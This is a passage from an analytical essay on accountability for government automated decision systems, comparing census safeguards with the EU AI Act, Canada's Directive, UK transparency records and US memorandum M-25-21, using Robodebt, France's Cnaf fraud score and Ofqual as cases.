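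Public bodies do not have to do any of this yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows. The main reasons given in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) are delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the duties. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems already in use until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If the score that France's Cnaf introduced in January 2026 counts as high-risk, the agency could use it unchanged for more than four years before the duties applied.

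Canada has regulated its own departments' use of automated decisions since 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must publish an impact assessment, update it when the system's functions or scope change, tell people in plain language that software will help to decide their case, and explain the decision afterwards. Departments complete the assessment with the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it. The answers determine the system's impact level, from 1 to 4. The Directive is government policy, not a statute, and Parliament has not passed an equivalent law. Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026) reports that a proposed AI law lapsed before the 2025 election, and that a privacy bill introduced in June 2026 has duties on automated decisions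 only in certain circumstances.

Canada also has a public register of AI in the federal government. The register, announced in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), began with 409 systems. It is evidence that departments are disclosing what they use, but a list of systems does not show how often those systems are wrong.

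In the United Kingdom, central government departments have had to publish transparency records since 2024 for algorithmic tools that influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. Each record describes the tool, its data, the role of staff and who is responsible for it. This requirement is also policy rather than statute, and departments were slow to follow it; the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. A statute, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone in more circumstances than before, but they must inform the person, let them respond, and give them a way to contest the decision and have a human review it.

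In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, keep monitoring it, and offer human review and appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices, but the agency must publish a summary of the waivers. Like Canada's Directive, the memorandum does not create a right to sue.

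Neither the EU nor the US rules would clearly have covered Robodebt. Both exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so Robodebt's method of dividing a year's pay by 26 would probably not count as AI. Canada's Directive takes the better approach by covering simple rules as well as learned models, since Robodebt did serious damage with a simple formula.

| Safeguard | Census evidence | Nearest present rule | What breaks |
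|---|---|---|---|
| Method fixed before results | Criteria published in 2000 made an awkward result hard to dismiss | EU: test thresholds set in advance | Software keeps changing, and no rival studies it |
| Published, independent measure of error | Surveys revealed a lasting racial gap | EU: declared accuracy; Canada: peer review | Some decisions have no true answer to compare with |
| Trial output on past data | Users found a serious fault before the 2020 tables came out | US: testing before use | Past case files are private |
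| Correction without a lawsuit | The Bureau revised 60 counts after 2020 | UK and US: human review; EU: explanation | The agency fixes one case and keeps the rule |
| Right to sue, with a deadline | Opponents stopped sampling in 1999, but Florida's plaintiffs sued too late | EU and UK: ordinary courts | Claimants lack lawyers, and versions disappear |
| Identified decision-maker | Mosbacher had to defend his 1991 refusal in court | Canada: a named senior official | Value choices look like technical settings |

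### A method fixed in advance

The Census Bureau published its criteria for adjusting the 2000 count before it had any survey results, and Congress made the division of House seats automatic before the 1930 census. The House law was hard to agree on because everyone could see which states would lose seats. According to the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Senator Arthur Vandenberg got it through by naming no formula in the bill, which provided only that the last method used would be used again. He also attached the bill to the law authorising the next census, which came with about 100,000 jobs that his colleagues wanted to hand out.

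The number of House seats is fixed, so a state can gain a seat only if another loses one, and a state that might lose has a reason to study the method. Nobody has the same reason to study a benefits formula, because no claimant loses money when the agency overcharges someone else. Fraud checks resemble House seats in that investigators have limited time, so dropping one family from the list moves another up. But the second family doesn't know it was next, so it won't study how the list is made either.

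If nobody is watching when an agency makes its decisions, the agency at least needs to be able to prove later what it did. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) suggests that, before making any decisions, the agency run its program through a function that turns the file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Changing even one letter of the program would produce a different string. The program can stay secret, but if a claimant sues, the agency gives it to the court, which repeats the calculation and checks that the strings match. With a more advanced technique, a zero-knowledge proof, the agency can show that a particular score came from the program behind the published string without revealing the program to anyone.

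Each version of the software can have its own string and date, and each decision letter can state which version the agency used. This answers much of the objection that a census happens once a decade while software may change every week. La Quadrature du Net had to request the code of Cnaf's 2018 model after the model had gone out of use. With a dated string for that model, a court could have checked that the agency was handing over the right code.

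The technique proves only that the agency applied the same rule to everyone. Robodebt did so and would have passed this test. Kroll and colleagues point out that publishing the code does not solve the problem either, because readers may be unable to predict what a complicated program will do or confirm that the agency ran it.

The AI Act contains a weaker version of this safeguard. Suppliers of high-risk systems must test them against measures and thresholds they set beforehand, but they need not publish those thresholds before the test. A public body must update its assessment of the risks to people's rights if it "considers" that something in the assessment has changed, which leaves a lot to its own judgement. Even Canada's test, a change in functions or scope, could miss a change like the Bureau's regrouping of its adjusted 1990 figures, which looked technical but would have decided whether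 Arizona gained a House seat.

Fixing a method in advance still protects against tampering, and cheap software makes it easier than it was in 2000 to prove that the method was fixed beforehand. But fixing the method does very little for someone it treats wrongly.

### An independent measure of error

Surveys taken after the census showed that it had missed a larger share of Black residents than white residents, which the count alone could not reveal. Many automated decisions can be checked in a similar way because the correct answer exists somewhere. In Australia, for example, employers knew what they had paid a worker each fortnight, even though the benefits department used an average.

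Suppose the department had obtained the payslips for 400 randomly chosen Robodebts and found that 120 of the debts were wrong. The estimated error rate would have been 30 per cent, plus or minus about 4.5 percentage points. Because the sample was random, it would have been evidence about all 433,000 people with unlawful debts. The tribunal made slightly more decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging, 431 in total, but those people had chosen to appeal, and the department could treat each case as an exception.

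A sample of 400 is too small to show whether the system treats minorities worse. If a group makes up 5 per cent of those affected, the sample will contain about 20 of its members, and the margin of error for them will be about 20 percentage points. To find differences in error rates between groups, an agency has to know who belongs to the small groups and sample extra people from them.

The 2026 amendments to EU law make this easier by allowing public bodies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in their systems if other data is not enough. This is useful because Cnaf could leave nationality out of its score and still give higher scores to households from outside the EU. But the agency does not have to carry out the check. Under this rule, it also must not share the data with anyone else, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever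 comes first. These limits have good privacy reasons, but they may prevent an outside expert from repeating the analysis, much as German cities could not check their census figures after officials had deleted the names.

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020), the legal scholars David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho propose "prospective benchmarking" for decisions in which staff would normally use their own judgement. The agency has staff decide a random share of cases without the software and compares the two sets of results. This is the closest equivalent to a post-enumeration survey in the legal literature. But staff can be wrong too, and Amsterdam found that its caseworkers were no better a guide to fairness than its model. The comparison can still be informative if staff and software make different mistakes, just as demographic analysis was useful in 2001 despite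 its own errors.

Some decisions cannot be checked against a true answer, such as the grade a pupil would have got in an exam that did not take place. Ofqual could test its model on data from 2019, but not on the teachers' rankings it relied on in 2020. A fraud score can be checked, but only by examining people's affairs. Cnaf did this with 12,000 randomly chosen files, and most of those households had no large overpayment. A household loses a few minutes to a census survey but may lose much more to a benefits check, so an agency should not suspend payments merely because it randomly selected someone for an audit.

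Existing rules mostly rely on a system's builders to report its accuracy. The AI Act requires suppliers to state accuracy in the instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires them to register those instructions in a database. The instructions for policing and migration systems are left out of the database, and the Commission's *Article 49* puts the remaining details of those systems in a non-public section.

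Canada requires peer review of automated decision systems at impact levels 2 to 4, according to government guidance. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers can be academics, campaign groups, commercial vendors or officials from other parts of government, and need a security clearance where the work calls for one. Since 2023, departments have also had to publish at least a summary of the review before launch, as the Secretariat had proposed. A good reviewer might have stopped Robodebt before it launched. But peer reviewers study a system's design before anyone uses it, so their report cannot replace a count of the mistakes the system makes later.

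Independence also depends on access to documents, which the Australian Ombudsman lacked when it investigated Robodebt. Under the amended AI Act, equality bodies and other rights authorities can obtain the documents that the Act requires, if necessary by having a regulator demand them from the agency. That could give benefit claimants a public body with reason to read the agency's files and challenge its decisions. This access would not extend to other documents, such as a damaging internal memo, that the Act does not require.

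### Trial output on past data

Outside users of the Census Bureau's demonstration data found a serious fault in its new privacy system in time for the Bureau to fix it. They did not have to understand the mathematics, because a planner who knew that a county had 900 residents could see the error if the trial table showed 1,000.

For the same reason, this safeguard can work for a learned model that nobody can read. Census imputation is a written rule that outsiders can follow step by step, whereas some models contain millions of numbers with no obvious meaning. But people can still compare such a model's inputs with its outputs. An agency may not need an unreadable model at all, since Cnaf's current score uses at most 17 variables in each of its parts and Amsterdam's used 15 inputs.

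Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because trial results for a benefits system would be about individuals and their money, while the tables the Bureau published were about places. One solution is to test the system on invented people. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron proposed that independent experts write hypothetical cases, ordinary and unusual, and that agencies run them before launch and after every change in policy. She described a Colorado benefits system in which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules. They had interpreted the law as they turned it into code, and had in effect made new policy without public notice.

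An invented claimant who worked for half the year and then went on benefits would have exposed the flaw in Robodebt. An invented chemistry class with two outstanding pupils would have shown how Ofqual's model limited top grades. Test files like these contain no real people, so the agency can publish them with the results.

Testing with invented cases reveals only the faults that someone thinks to look for. The Bureau's users found its bias in real data because they knew the places the data described. An agency can get some of the same benefit by showing past results to the people who know the cases best. Ofqual could have done this with schools. A benefits agency could show advice centres the trial results of former clients who agree. Abdu and colleagues found that the Bureau's materials were useful mainly to groups with an expert they trusted, and claimants are even less likely than a small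 tribe to employ a statistician.

Trial runs are also a better way to decide whether a software change matters. The agency can run the old and new versions on the same 100,000 closed files and count how many results differ. If the new version would send investigators to 3,000 households that the old one would not, the agency should tell the public, even if the programmers call the change small. A computer can repeat this test every week, which a census office could never do with a national count.

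None of the current rules goes this far. Memorandum M-25-21 requires testing before use and the AI Act requires a rights assessment, but neither requires agencies to publish results that outsiders can compare with cases they know. Under the AI Act, the public would see a summary of the assessment. The Bureau could have written an honest summary of its first trial in 2019 without mentioning the extra people in rural counties, because its staff did not yet understand how serious the problem was.

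Past data can also mislead. Amsterdam's developers reduced their model's bias on old cases, but a different bias appeared among real applicants. An agency should therefore follow the trial with a period in which the software scores new cases but staff do not see or act on the scores. With that addition, trial output is the census safeguard that transfers best to automated decisions.

### Correction without a lawsuit

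Cities could ask the Census Bureau to correct mistakes in the 2020 count, but only if the Bureau already had the right information and had mishandled it. Someone challenging an automated decision should have an easier task, because the dispute is about facts they know from their own life, such as where they worked and who lives with them. But they usually lack an explanation of how the software used those facts.

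The EU's highest court set out what that explanation must contain after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to know which personal data the firm had used and how. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result. If the firm believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

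For the French family with a score of 0.59, such an explanation could show that the score would be about 0.4 without a child over 19. The family could then check whether the agency had the child's age right. In England, the second chemistry pupil would have learned that getting an A* required taking first place from a classmate, which shows the flaw in the model more clearly than its 300-page technical report did.

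The ruling applies the GDPR, which also covers public agencies, but people have a right to this explanation only if the decision was automated. Agencies can argue, as Cnaf has, that a staff member made the final decision. Britain's new rights have the same weakness, since they apply only where no human was meaningfully involved. The AI Act goes further. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask for a clear explanation of a decision that significantly affects them and that an official took "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The amending law did not postpone this article, but it did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the right will probably have little practical effect until December 2027.

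According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, agencies could avoid the duty to explain by arguing that their systems fall under one of the Act's exceptions. The risk is lower for fraud scores, because the exceptions do not cover systems that profile individuals. But the 2026 amendments have made other claims harder to check, because suppliers no longer have to summarise their reasons when they register which exception they rely on.

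Human review may protect people less than it appears to. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. Reviewers tend to accept the software's mistakes and sometimes overrule it when it is right. An agency can then cite the reviewer as proof that a faulty system is safe. These findings are a strong argument against relying on a clerk who approves hundreds of scores a day. They apply less to an appeal in which the claimant brings new evidence, such as a payslip, and the official has time to read it.

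More seriously, an agency can correct one case and keep the faulty rule, as the Australian department did for years with Robodebt. Detroit's experience was more encouraging, because changing the method added nearly three times as many people to the city's 2022 population estimate as the formal challenge had. Citron saw that the test American courts usually use to decide how much procedure the government owes someone makes this problem worse. Courts weigh the cost of a safeguard against its value to that person, so paying an expert to examine the code looks wasteful in a dispute over a small benefit. She argued that courts should also count the value to everyone else affected by any fault the expert finds.

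An agency could apply the same reasoning without waiting for a court. When an appeal reveals an error caused by the software, the agency should search its records for everyone with the same error and contact them. It already has their files, and unlike the Bureau, it can correct the error without taking anything from neighbours. None of the rules described here clearly requires this search. Without it, corrections made outside court will mainly help people who have kept their paperwork.

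### A right to sue before it is too late

In 1997 Congress gave people a right to challenge the census's statistical methods before the count, in a special court, and opponents of sampling used it to win in 1999. The Florida plaintiffs waited until 2025 and missed the deadline. A right to sue over an automated decision system needs both an early chance to challenge the method and a clear deadline for doing so.

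The usual objection is that benefit claimants, unlike states, lack lawyers. Robodebt supports this, since the scheme ran for years before a publicly funded legal service brought the case that ended it. That case also shows that one well-chosen claimant can be enough if an organisation pays for the case. In France, groups that had never received a home visit were able to sue over the score. The 1997 census law similarly allows any resident of a state that might lose representation to sue. A law on automated decisions could give legal aid services and ombudsmen the right to challenge a method without first finding a victim. In US federal courts, they would still need to represent someone with a concrete injury.

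American claimants face another obstacle in challenging fraud scores. Engstrom and Ho point out that US courts are reluctant to review how agencies choose whom to investigate, because they regard enforcement as a matter for the agency. A person can contest the debt that follows an investigation but may not be able to contest the score that prompted it. An innocent family ends up with no debt, so it may have nothing to challenge in court.

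Census deadlines do not work well for automated decisions. The Bureau releases the state totals publicly, but a person may not learn about a score until long after the agency calculated it. Deanna Amato's letters, for example, went to an old address. The AI Act requires public bodies to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated records for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Someone who learns of a decision after a year could therefore still have time to sue but find that the evidence is gone. The agency should keep the records at least until the deadline for bringing a claim has passed.

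The EU's amending law has a better model for the deadline in its rules for the EU's own AI regulator. The regulator generally has five years to act, but if an infringement continues, the five years begin only when it stops. An equivalent rule for claimants would prevent an agency from becoming immune by using an unlawful system for long enough. Claimants also would not need to file a new case for every version of software that changes often.

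Courts also need to be able to finish such cases after the agency concedes. The Australian government conceded Amato's claim about a week before the hearing, and she got a useful ruling only because the court still recorded why the debt was unlawful. An agency that can end a lawsuit by cancelling one debt or updating its software can avoid a ruling on its method indefinitely. When an agency replaces what was challenged, French courts now allow claimants to ask for a ruling on the replacement. Elsewhere, a right to sue is likely to help individuals more than it changes the system, unless the law lets the case continue after the agency has conceded the individual claim.

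### Someone to answer for the value choices

When Robert Mosbacher refused to adjust the 1990 census, he published his reasons and was clearly responsible for the decision. Responsibility for the privacy noise in 2020 was less clear, because the Bureau chose whose numbers should be exact but presented that choice as a consequence of mathematics. Automated systems contain many such choices. Cnaf decided to look for overpayments but not underpayments, and its managers decide how far down the list investigators should go.

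Canada has the clearest rule on who is responsible for a system. Its Directive makes a named senior official, usually an assistant deputy minister, responsible for each one. Systems at the highest impact level also need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. British transparency records also identify a responsible owner. In the United States, an agency's chief AI officer must sign any waiver of the minimum practices. The EU's AI Act places its duties on the public body as a whole, so a department could comply even if no individual had approved the most important choices.

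Putting an official's name on a form does little unless the official also has to write down what they decided. For a fraud score, they could state how many innocent households the agency is willing to visit for each large overpayment it finds. At a score of 0.59, if the scores are accurate, investigators would visit 41 innocent households for every 59 large overpayments. An official who accepts this ratio should have to defend it in public, and should not leave a statistician to choose it.

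*The Automated Administrative State* (2021), which Citron wrote with Ryan Calo, is more sceptical than her earlier work. Legislatures give agencies power because agency staff have expertise and can exercise judgement. Citron and Calo argue that an agency weakens the case for having that power if it hands its judgement to software that its staff cannot explain. Better notices and appeals do not solve this problem. Green likewise wants agencies to justify the use of an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence and public review. Amsterdam's welfare recipients made the same demand when they objected to Smart Check's purpose as well as its errors.

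This safeguard also works well for government algorithms, because officials make value choices in both censuses and algorithms and can put their names to them. It fails if nobody can act on what the officials reveal. Scott Morrison's approval for developing Robodebt was on file from February 2015, but he did not have to explain it to a public inquiry until after a change of government seven years later. A parliamentary committee or auditor could have asked him the same questions while the department was still sending Robodebt letters, if it had known about the file and had the power to demand it.
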